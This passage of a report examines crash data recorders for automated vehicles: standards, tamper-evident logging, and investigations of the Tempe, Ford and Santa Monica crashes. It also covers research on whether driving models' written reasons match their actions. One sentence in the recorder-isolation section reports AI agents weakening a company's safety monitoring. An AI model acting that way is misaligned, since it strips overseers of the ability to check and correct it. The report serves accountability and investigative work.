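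Images help to distinguish sensor faults from perception errors, because they show whether the camera had a clear view of a cyclist missing from the object list. In the March draft, the field for whether images were required was still blank. In April, the drafters marked images "Mandatory" from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working party above them adopted the change in May, and the June texts include it. The seconds after the trigger matter because a car can cause further injury if it moves again while someone is underneath or beside it.

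The rules allow the data to be stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it must be possible to retrieve the data through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, which would address the problem of files that only the manufacturer's tools can open. The car's display must also show when a feature was activated and deactivated, though data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. A police officer at the roadside could perhaps see from the dashboard that the ADS had been on, without special equipment.

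Chen and Hynd also expect recorders to keep data for a defined period. This period matters more for a DSSAD than for an EDR, because someone may report a light collision weeks later, after the car has driven thousands of kilometres and many more events have triggered recordings.

### Disputes over triggers and intervals

The drafters left near misses for a second phase. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) includes a proposal for that phase, which the European Commission submitted in February 2026. One possible trigger for recording is a short time to collision, which is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 50 km/h that is 20 metres from a stationary vehicle has about 1.4 seconds. The recorder would save data if this time fell below a set threshold, even if the car then stopped in time.

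The argument for such a trigger is that collisions are too rare to reveal most weaknesses. Chen and Hynd describe the task as finding a dataset that covers near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions, so that regulators can judge whether the ADS performs as promised. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group noted in March 2026 that it still had to clarify what counts as a near miss and what recording them would contribute to safety. That caution seems justified, because the trigger would depend on the car's own perception, and the software can't calculate a time to collision for a cyclist it never detected. Under a plan put to WP.29 in November, draft amendments would be ready by January 2028 and a final round by January 2029.

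The speed-change trigger that suits a car can miss a serious crash involving a truck or bus. If a 40-tonne truck hits a stationary 1.5-tonne car at 50 km/h and pushes it along, the truck loses less than 2 km/h. UN Regulation 169, the EDR rule for heavy vehicles, uses other triggers, including sudden deceleration, the activation of safety systems and the vehicle's last stop. CLEPA and OICA, the international carmakers' association, opposed carrying these over to the DSSAD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), they argued that none of the three reliably indicates a crash, and that sudden deceleration is too sensitive if the recorder has to keep time-series data for several months. They would rely on detected collisions, together with either an optional air bag trigger or a new independent one.

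The industry's concern about memory is reasonable, because a city bus brakes hard many times a month and each event would add another set of images and object lists. But if recording depends mainly on detected collisions, a truck must be able to sense a light impact anywhere along 16 metres of bodywork, and it can hit a cyclist without the impact registering in the cab.

Governments and manufacturers also disagree about how often an EDR should take measurements. The group chose ten samples a second over two at its March 2026 meeting, according to the meeting notes. Regulators wanted the higher rate for reconstructing accidents, and industry objected to the burden of implementing it. At 50 km/h a car travels about 7 metres between samples at the lower rate and 1.4 metres at the higher one, so the rate could affect whether an investigator can tell if braking began before or after a pedestrian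 stepped out. The dispute was still unresolved at the June meeting. A report of that meeting shows the sampling rates in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text not yet agreed, as GlobalAutoRegs notes.

In February the group could not agree on how long an EDR should record around an automatic braking event, or whether the storage must resist fire. It also put off deciding whether automated vehicles need their own EDR rules, because it first wanted to see how far those rules would overlap with the DSSAD.

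### Standards from SAE, IEEE and China

Engineers had written voluntary standards for automated vehicles before the UN finished its annex. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (J3197, 2021) defines a minimum set of data for Level 3 to Level 5 systems and a common record format. The logger supplements an EDR rather than replacing it. SAE's reason for having the logger is that the ADS may detect a collision that no person sees.

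J3197 recommends recording five seconds of data before the event, like the original EDR rule, and up to 250 milliseconds afterwards for impact and rollover sensors, because sensors or connections may fail in a crash. If a driverless taxi stops, consults a remote assistant and then moves off, the decisive error may come well before those five seconds. SAE wrote that "no facts" supported the idea that a longer recording would change the outcome of any crash analysis. That was reasonable in 2021, when SAE described automated driving as not yet commercially deployed, but it is harder to defend for such a taxi.

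IEEE, the engineers' professional body, issued its own DSSAD standard, 1616.1 (IEEE, 2023). It closely follows earlier work, citing IEEE's EDR standard, the US Part 563 rule, and a paper from the UN drafting process that compares EDRs and DSSADs. Like J3197, the standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

China went further and made its standard mandatory. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to new models seeking approval. It describes two types of recorder. Type I stores time-stamped events and saves more data after an impact or an "event with collision risk", which occurs whenever the ADS requests braking harder than 5 m/s². Engineers test this trigger by having another vehicle cut in front of the test car. Type II records continuously while the ADS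 is on. Cars and light vans may have either type, but buses and heavier trucks must have Type II.

China therefore already requires the kind of near-miss trigger that the UN group postponed. Its standard also avoids the dispute over heavy-vehicle triggers, since a Type II recorder can save data from a crash without detecting the crash. The disadvantage is the amount of storage the standard requires in the vehicle. When that storage fills up, new data overwrites older data, so the record of a collision that nobody notices could still be lost.

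### One collision, five recorders

The invented taxi collision from the start of the report shows how much the record depends on the trigger. Suppose the taxi stops for the bag 25 seconds before impact and sends a query to the remote assistant 17 seconds before impact. The assistant answers 4 seconds before impact, and the taxi moves off a second later. It reaches 12 km/h, the ADS requests braking at 5.5 m/s², and 0.3 seconds later the taxi hits the cyclist at about 6 km/h.

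Braking and impact together change the car's speed by only about 3 km/h within any 150 milliseconds, and no air bag inflates. An EDR under Regulation 160 would therefore probably save nothing, leaving no trace of the gentle acceleration followed by sharp braking. The table assumes that the other recorders work as intended.

| Question | EDR, Regulation 160 | SAE J3197 logger | UN DSSAD | China, Type I | China, Type II |
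|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the ADS on? | No record | Yes, if triggered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When did the software first detect the cyclist? | No record | Probably, within the last 5 seconds, if triggered | Yes, if the car detected the collision | Probably, because of the hard braking | Probably |
| Was the cyclist visible to the camera? | No record | Possibly, if triggered | Yes, from 7 seconds before, if the car detected the collision | Possibly | Possibly |
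| Did the car move again after the impact? | No record | Only in the first 250 milliseconds | Yes, for 7 seconds, if the car detected the collision | Possibly | Yes |
| Why did it stop 25 seconds earlier? | No record | No | Only if the stop counted as a fallback or an ODD exit | Only if it also braked hard then | Probably |

If the software had never detected the cyclist, it would not have requested braking, and the Chinese Type I recorder would probably have kept only its time-stamped events. The UN recorder could still have saved images and the object list if the car detected the contact. A Type II recorder would have had the data either way, until newer data overwrote it.

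The seven-second window would include the remote assistant's answer but not the question, which the car had sent ten seconds too early to be included. A standard image from the car's camera also doesn't show what was on the assistant's screen. UN drafters still listed remote assistance as unresolved in February 2026, so an investigator would have to ask the operator for the control centre's log to find out which question the assistant had answered.

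## What keeps a record complete and unaltered?

The investigator would get the control centre's log from the company whose assistant and software are under scrutiny. Entries may be missing, someone may have changed them, the times may be wrong, or the crash may have destroyed the only copy. Each problem needs its own safeguard, because a signature that reveals changes to a log can't recover one that burned with the recorder.

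The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from a UK network of safety engineers, makes similar distinctions. It defines complete data as having "nothing missing or lost", and lists sequencing, timeliness and availability separately. But it defines integrity as data being "correct, true and unaltered", which combines accuracy with freedom from alteration, though the two need different evidence. Cryptography can show that nobody changed an entry after the recorder wrote it, but not that the entry was true, which depends on the sensors and software that supplied it.

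### A log with three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length number, called a hash, which serves as the data's fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every later hash.

A toy hash can illustrate this using the invented taxi's log. Each entry becomes a number, with the seconds on the clock followed by an event code: 1 for a question, 5 for the answer "yes", 6 for "no" and 9 for moving off. The toy hash adds the previous hash to that number, multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last three digits.

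| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 21:14:13, car sends question | 131 | (131 + 0) × 7 = 917 | 917 |
| 2. 21:14:26, assistant answers "yes" | 265 | (265 + 917) × 7 = 8,274 | 274 |
| 3. 21:14:27, car moves off | 279 | (279 + 274) × 7 = 3,871 | 871 |

Suppose an employee wants to protect the assistant and changes the answer to "no", as if the car had ignored it. Entry 2 becomes 266, and its hash should now be 281, but the log still holds 274. If the employee replaces 274 with 281, entry 3 no longer fits, because its hash should now be 920 but the log holds 871. Changing 871 to 920 makes the file consistent again. Only someone who had kept a copy of 871 elsewhere could then expose the forgery.

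*AuditWeave* (2026), a design for evidence logs, uses the same construction with a standard hash function, SHA-256, and also includes each entry's position in the hash. Its checking routine locates an altered entry by recomputing every hash and comparing each entry's copy of the previous hash with the real one. It needs only one file and no network. The toy version has 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could soon find a different entry with the same hash. SHA-256 has about 10^77, and nobody has published a practical way to produce a match.

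A digital signature makes it harder to rewrite the whole chain. The recorder uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the latest hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The employee could recalculate the chain to end in 920 but could not sign that number without the private key. But an intruder who takes over the recorder can have new entries signed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that hash chains protect only entries written before the intrusion. Even those entries are safe only if the recorder regularly replaces its key and destroys the old one, or sends its hashes elsewhere. Otherwise, the intruder could rewrite them and sign the new version.

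Road transport already uses related methods. Gibraltar Laws' *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), a copy of the EU rules for the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours, covers data that trucks send to roadside inspectors. The data must carry the time of its last update, and the system can send a packet of security data with every packet of content. Only the control authorities and those they share it with may know what the security data contains. A crash victim's lawyer would need a more open method, such as a signature that can be checked with a public key.

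### What a valid chain can miss

If the employee deletes only entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. It ends in 274, with a genuine signature if the recorder signs every entry. *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains* (2007) notes that an attacker with the first element of a trusted chain could fake every later element except the last. Someone outside the company therefore needs to hold the latest hash, or at least know how many entries there should be.

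A chain also doesn't reveal events that the system never recorded. If the taxi's software never detects the cyclist, entry 3 is the last before the impact, and every hash and signature is still correct. Engineers can make some gaps visible by having the recorder write a short "still running" entry every second, which takes less than 9 megabytes a day at 100 bytes per entry. A missing minute would then show that the recorder had stopped, but even a log with no gaps could omit something the perception software failed to detect.

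False data can also get a valid signature. If a faulty wheel sensor reports 45 km/h when the car is doing 50, the recorder will sign 45. Similarly, the car might log the question to the assistant as "Is it safe to drive over the object?" while faulty software in the control centre displays "Is the way clear?". *An online algorithm* assumes that whoever started the data capture is trustworthy, and leaves open whether the data were correct.

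The remedy is a second source that does not share the fault. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews a framework by Oham and colleagues in which nearby automated vehicles supply signed evidence about a crash. A passing car's camera could contradict the wheel sensor, but only if another car was nearby. To establish what was on the screen, the control centre could store what it displayed as well as what it received.

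### When two clocks disagree

A hash chain fixes the order of entries within one log regardless of its clock, but comparing two logs depends on their clocks. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, a 200-millisecond offset between two logs corresponds to 2.8 metres of travel.

Suppose a roadside camera's log shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at 12.0 seconds past the minute, and the car's log shows the brakes coming on at 12.1. If the clocks agree, the car reacted in 0.1 seconds. If the camera's clock is 200 milliseconds fast, the pedestrian really stepped out at 11.8, and the car took 0.3 seconds to react and travelled 4.2 metres before braking. If the camera's clock is 200 milliseconds slow, the car braked before the pedestrian stepped out, perhaps for some other reason.

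A quartz clock that gains or loses 20 parts per million will be off by 200 milliseconds in less than three hours.

A car can estimate how far its clock is from a time server's by exchanging messages with the server. Suppose the car sends a request when its own clock reads 0 milliseconds. The server's clock reads 240 when the request arrives and 250 when the reply leaves, and the car's clock reads 90 when the reply arrives. The request seems to have taken 240 milliseconds, and the reply seems to have arrived 160 milliseconds before it left. If both journeys took equally long, the car's clock is slow by (240 + 160) / 2 = 200 milliseconds. The messages spent 80 milliseconds in transit, so if one journey took nearly all of that time, the estimate could be wrong by up to 40 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre. The car should log each measurement as well as correct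 its clock, so that an investigator can work out how far to trust the times logged between measurements.

The recorder rules are much coarser than this. UN Regulation 157 requires times only to the second, and a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) describes a draft amendment that would still keep the date and time out of EDR files, while extending the rules to vehicles that either a driver or an ADS can operate. Leaving them out protects privacy, but an investigator then has to align the EDR with other logs using an event that appears in both, such as the jolt of the impact. Small timing errors can matter a great deal near a handover because, as Chen and Hynd explain, liability in Great Britain depends on whether the automation was in control.

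Linked logs can sometimes establish the order of events without accurate clocks. *Accountability of Things* (2023) proposes "log receipts", which let one device keep proof of what is in another's log. In the taxi case, the control centre could store the hash 917 that arrived with the question, and the car could store a hash that arrived with the answer. Nobody can copy a hash before it exists, so the two logs would prove that the question came first, then the answer, and then the car's movement, even if the centre's clock ran two seconds fast. They would not show how long the assistant took to answer.

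### On the vehicle or in the cloud?

*Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) points out that if a crash destroys a car's only recorder, its data cannot be restored or verified. Aircraft recorders must withstand severe impact and fire. The UN drafters left fire resistance unsettled for EDRs, but survivability is among the proposals for the next two stages of their work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* dates those stages to March 2027 and November 2028.

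Spreading copies around the vehicle offers some protection. *A Distributed `Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification* (2020) proposes that each networked device in a car regularly hash its software version with the date and time, and that the hashes be spread over several units. If the perception computer stopped responding, an investigator could get its last hash from another unit and check it against the version the manufacturer says was installed. But the hash couldn't restore the computer's lost data, and a fire could destroy every unit at once.

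Sending data off the vehicle protects it from the fire. In September 2023 a co-chair of the UN recorder group raised the possibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD* (2023), whereas Regulation 160 had considered only on-board storage. ITU's *Security guidelines for cloud-based event data recorders in automotive environments* (2023), also called X.1380, come from the UN's telecommunications agency and cover both EDRs and DSSADs. They start from the danger that locally held data could be lost or destroyed. They also warn of vulnerabilities in collecting, transferring, storing, managing and using data. ITU groups its security requirements under five headings, which the table explains in their usual engineering sense:

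| X.1380 heading | Usual meaning | What it would prevent in the taxi case |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The device checks its own software before starting it | A doctored recorder program that skips entries |
| Secure log | Entries carry protection against later changes | An unnoticed change from "yes" to "no" |
| Secure communication | Car and cloud encrypt data and verify each other | A stranger reading or replacing images in transit |
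| Secure access | Only approved accounts can reach the files | A whole shift opening the footage |
| Secure update | The device accepts only authorised new software | A false update that switches recording off |

The main weakness of cloud storage after a crash is upload time. Suppose a car has six cameras, each taking ten images a second at 300 kilobytes an image. The 2026 rules require 14 seconds of images, which would total about 250 megabytes and take about 100 seconds to upload over a mobile connection at 20 megabits a second. If the crash cuts the power or breaks the aerial, most of the images will never leave the car. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes, so the car could send hashes and time-stamped events immediately and upload the images later. For most vehicles, combining on-board and cloud storage in this way seems better than using either alone, though the images still need a memory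 unit that survives the crash.

Cloud storage also requires trust in whoever runs it. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives the example of CloudTrail, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) logging service whose integrity checks rely on trusting AWS. That assumption fails when the operator is a party to the dispute, as a taxi company would be if it stored its own logs. In a scheme by Liu and colleagues, which *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* also reviews, the car sends EDR data to both the manufacturer and a separate cloud server, and gives nearby vehicles evidence that it did so. A simpler arrangement would store the latest hash with a regulator or an independent time-stamping service, which at one hash a second would take about a gigabyte a year.

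### Keeping the recorder out of the software's reach

The software that drives the car should not be able to edit its recorder or switch it off. The most ordinary risk is that a fault that freezes the driving software could also freeze a recorder running on the same computer, ending the record just where the investigator needs it. Deliberate tampering is less likely but harder to rule out afterwards, because a gap in the record could be caused by a fault, an attack or the software itself. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

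Cloud engineers already have rules for keeping logs complete and unaltered. *Logs are Tampered With or Deleted*, from Common Cloud Controls' catalogue of security controls, requires a service to send its access logs to an outside location that the service cannot manipulate. It also requires a lock that prevents audit logs from being deleted before a set date. Guidance from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a US cybersecurity research group, adds separation of duties, so that an intruder with one account cannot disable the logs.

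In a car, the driving software would be able to add entries to the record but not change or delete them. The recorder would have its own processor, backup power and signing key. It would also read wheel speeds and brake commands directly from the vehicle's network, so that an investigator could compare them with the driving software's entries. This connection should only carry data to the recorder, because a recorder that could send brake commands would be a new danger. Physical access also needs to be controlled, and IEEE's recorder standard includes a lockout to stop people from manipulating data through the diagnostic port.

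Even a separate recorder depends on the driving computer for the output of learned components. The list of objects that the software detected exists only inside that computer, so the recorder can only store the version it receives. Independent camera images let an investigator check that list against the scene. Staff permissions also need to be separated. If the engineer who installs a new perception model can also replace the recorder's software, one account can change both the vehicle's behaviour and the evidence of it.

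### What protection costs

Hashes and signatures take up little space; most of the data is images. Streaming everything from the six cameras would produce about 65 gigabytes an hour, or about 650 terabytes a day for 1,000 taxis that each work ten hours. Recording only around triggers greatly reduces this volume but makes the record less complete.

Privacy rules can conflict with a chain that nobody may alter. German law, for example, sets deadlines for deleting control-transfer data, but deleting an entry breaks the chain. Designers can avoid this by chaining only the hash of each image or entry and storing the content separately. Deleting the content then leaves the hash in place, so the chain can still be verified. Short entries such as number plates need more care, because anyone could hash every possible plate until one matched. Adding a random value before hashing prevents this if the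 holder deletes that value along with the plate. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists a control that automatically removes sensitive data from logs. In a chained log, this removal has to happen before the recorder computes the hash.

Safeguards can themselves fail. An expired key may make genuine entries look forged, and a bad time server could shift the clocks of a whole fleet. A car may stay in use for 15 years, so its recorder needs a way to change signature methods if researchers find a weakness in one. The hardest choice is what the car should do when its recorder stops. Halting at once could leave passengers in a live lane because of a failed memory chip, but letting the car run indefinitely gives the operator little reason to repair the recorder. A reasonable compromise is for the car to finish its trip, send an alert, and then keep the ADS off until someone has fixed the fault.

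## What can investigators learn from the record of a crash?

On 18 March 2018 an automated test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The main public account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. This time the recorders worked, and Uber gave investigators data from the whole 39-minute trip on public roads and played back the sensor data for them. Volvo's modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data, but their motion data matched Uber's, which gave investigators a second source for the car's movements, though not for what its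 software had perceived.

### Tempe, second by second

The table combines the ADS log with video of the operator from an inward-facing camera. At 44 mph (71 km/h), the car covered about 20 metres every second.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted for her | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | None | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Car at 44 mph |
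| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Speed steady |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Speed steady |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Speed steady |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | Speed steady |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Speed steady |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Speed steady |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
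| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Too late to steer round her; software suppresses braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator steers; car at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman crossing the road more than five seconds before impact, and the ADS reported no fault during the trip, so an error log would have been blank. The software failed to predict her path correctly. It based its predictions on an object's class and earlier positions, but stopped using those positions whenever the class changed. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary, so it counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path, and it generally assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Neither assumption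 fits a person walking across the road. Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have helped immediately either. The software did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk meant to cross, and could predict a crossing only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

When the software detected the emergency, avoiding the pedestrian would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car could not avoid a collision within the software's limits, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact.

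The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her tag unusual events, but the tablet's log showed no interaction just before the crash. Her phone was outside the camera's view. Records from a video-streaming company showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

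Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the forward video suggested. The woman becomes visible in the video about two seconds before impact, so someone who watched only the video might have reached a different conclusion. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) before the impact point.

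### Supervision that left no record

Uber could have caught the operator's habit earlier by reviewing video from its inward-facing cameras. The company told the NTSB that managers spot-checked this video, but it could not document how often because it recorded a check only when managers found an infraction. It described the checks as infrequent and usually prompted by a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

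Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers checking recordings identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. An auditor can't calculate the violation rate without knowing how many recordings the managers watched. If they watched 20, almost every operator they checked was using a phone, but if they watched 2,000, the rate was about 1%. The auditor could have calculated the rate if managers had logged every review with the date, the reviewer and the result.

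### Standard data after Williston

US investigators had already asked for better records before Tempe. In May 2016, a driver died near Williston, Florida, while using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system. In response, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation in 2017 to define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash. It asked NHTSA to use that list as a benchmark for new vehicles, with the data readily available to investigators. It also asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and require companies to report crashes and the miles driven with automation on.

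In comments to NHTSA, the NTSB (2021) wrote that event data recorders (EDRs) in recent automated-vehicle crashes did not record whether automation was on or which objects it had detected. Investigators had to ask the manufacturer or operator for other data. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the NTSB's overview of its automation cases, includes among the recurring problems the lack of any requirement to record how such systems operate.

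In March, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) classified the three recommendations as "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded", and the NTSB (2026) notified the department and NHTSA in letters dated 14 April. The NTSB now recommends instead that NHTSA require EDRs in new cars capable of Level 2 assistance to record whether the system was available, whether it was on or had blocked activation, what alerts it gave and whether it had faults. These records would settle many disputes about who was driving. But the recommendation does not cover automated driving systems such as the one in Tempe, and its minimum list of data omits detected objects. The NTSB cannot compel NHTSA to act, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a planned first step towards adding partial automation to the EDR rule.

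Two 2024 crashes of Ford cars under driver assistance show how much investigators still depend on the manufacturer. In San Antonio, the module for Ford's BlueCruise system failed to record the crash. Ford suggested a loss of power, but the hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and the NTSB never found the reason. In Philadelphia, the module saved two seconds of data before impact, but investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to read it.

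The Philadelphia car also recorded a misleading label. Its driver-monitoring system logged the driver as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, yet she did not react to the stopped cars ahead. One saved image showed a rectangular object in her hand. Investigators then tested the same model of car with another driver, who looked at a phone held above the steering wheel, and the system classified this as looking through the windscreen. In Tempe, investigators had continuous video, so they could judge the operator's gaze themselves.

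### What video established in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old student near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An early news report, *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, described the child running from behind a double-parked SUV. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draw on footage from a school surveillance camera and the taxi's own cameras, describe a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign. The student got out of the fifth vehicle by its right rear door, went to the front of it and crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The taxi, which had been travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight.

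The door she used faced away from the taxi, so the taxi's cameras probably had little chance of capturing it opening. A camera outside the vehicle is valuable because it can show what the car could not have detected as well as what it missed.

The video findings do not establish the impact speed. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives it as under 6 mph, but the NTSB's preliminary account gives no figure. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in less than two seconds, so the taxi's log should show how fast it was going before the limit rose.

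### Can a log explain why a learned system acted?

Investigators can explain the failed path prediction well from the Tempe log. The software stopped using earlier positions because its designers had built it that way, and after the crash Uber changed the design to keep them. Investigators can't tell from the log why the perception software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, because a learned classifier gives each class a score but no reason. Engineers can only look for patterns across many similar cases.

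In the Tempe crash, investigators could at least locate the error because Uber's software was modular. One part detected and classified objects, another predicted their paths, and another planned the car's movement. Each passed on results labeled in words a person can read, such as "bicycle" or "static".

An end-to-end network is a single trained model that turns camera images and the car's recent motion into a planned path. Its intermediate results are long lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. If such a network had been driving in Tempe, the record might have held only the images, the speed and a planned path that went straight ahead. An investigator could not have told from these whether the network had failed to detect the woman or had wrongly predicted her movement.

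Developers can train an end-to-end network to also output a list of objects, which gives the recorder a readable entry to store. The list may still mislead, because the network could plan its path from other features without using the list. The entry "cyclist detected" would then be true but have no bearing on the decision. An investigator has to experiment with the network to find out what it responded to.

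### Replaying a crash, and changing it

In the basic experiment, engineers replay the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software and check that it reproduces the outputs recorded at the time of the crash. They can then change one thing and run it again. If removing a pedestrian from the images doesn't change the planned path, the network was probably not responding to the pedestrian. If the software makes the right prediction when it keeps an object's earlier positions, losing those positions was a cause of the error.

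Volvo and Uber both simulated the Tempe crash with changes to the car's systems. Volvo tested whether its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, would have helped. It ran 20 simulations, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

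Both simulations isolate a cause less clearly than they appear to. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors were perfect and that the woman kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successful runs, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. Video of the crash shows her looking over her shoulder at the car about a second before impact, and she might have stopped. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicle safety, did not need to assume perfect sensors because it used a real car and a dummy. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber's simulation used new software with several changes, including better path prediction and no suppression of braking, so its success does not show which change mattered. Uber's engineers had also studied this crash, so the software's success there is weak evidence of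 how it would perform in a different crash scenario.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if the software had not suppressed braking for one second but had kept its other limits. One limit, of 5 m/s³, restricted how fast braking could build up, so the car would have taken more than a second to reach full permitted braking. Assuming the woman was in the same place, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have reduced the impact speed much less than also raising the limit.

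Altered replays get less reliable the further they depart from the recording. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recorded images no longer match its position, so the simulator has to generate what the cameras would have seen. It also has to estimate how other road users would have reacted.

Simulating a human driver in place of the machine requires still more assumptions. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, in Waymo's model of the Santa Monica collision, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That result depends on the reaction time, braking and approach speed Waymo assumed for the driver. If the model started the human at 17 mph, it could not test whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly beside a queue of cars outside a school. The comparison may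 well be right, but an outsider would need the model and the logged data to check it.

### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

In 2017, the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant data on the system's internal state. "Ethical" refers to accountability, because people could use the record of what the machine did to establish responsibility after an accident.

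The Tempe crash supports the proposal, since investigators learned far more from the internal data than they could have from the car's speed and controls. But Uber's data were useful because its software had internal states with readable names. A recorder could store every intermediate number in an end-to-end network, and investigators might still be able to interpret little of it without rerunning the exact model on the same inputs.

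IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, came from a working group that Winfield chaired. It sets testable levels of transparency for different groups of people, including accident investigators, so a buyer or regulator can ask for a specific level instead of a vague promise of "explainability". The standard calls for information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour and understandable to the person receiving it. These aims can conflict in a learned system, because a fluent explanation may be wrong and the full set of internal numbers, though accurate, is unreadable.

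### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some recent driving models produce such explanations themselves. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and outputs a planned path. A log can store that sentence, but it helps an investigator only if it is faithful, which *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) defines as reflecting the process behind the decision. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, describes designs in which the network produces the text and the path from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. In those designs, the logged sentence may be plausible even though it played no part in the decision.

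In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models, using recorded driving scenes. They kept the images the same, edited the model's own reasoning and measured how far the planned path moved. A typical edit changed "nudge left" to "nudge right". Because any change of wording might affect the path, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

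Changing the meaning of the text had a limited effect. For two models, AutoVLA and ORION, it moved the path on average about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as much as blanking the cameras, so these models depended more on having some text than on its meaning. The most responsive model was Alpamayo-1.5, where changing the meaning had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Its largest average shift was about 0.6 metres.

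A second test compared the direction each model stated with the direction of its unedited path:

| Model | Scenes where the path went the stated way | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. This measure may underrate them, because it uses only the side on which the path ends, and a bend in the road could outweigh a small move around a parked truck. AutoVLA's words nearly always matched its path, yet changing their meaning barely moved the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, so the words and the path could match because both follow the instruction. A match in the log is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason determined the path.

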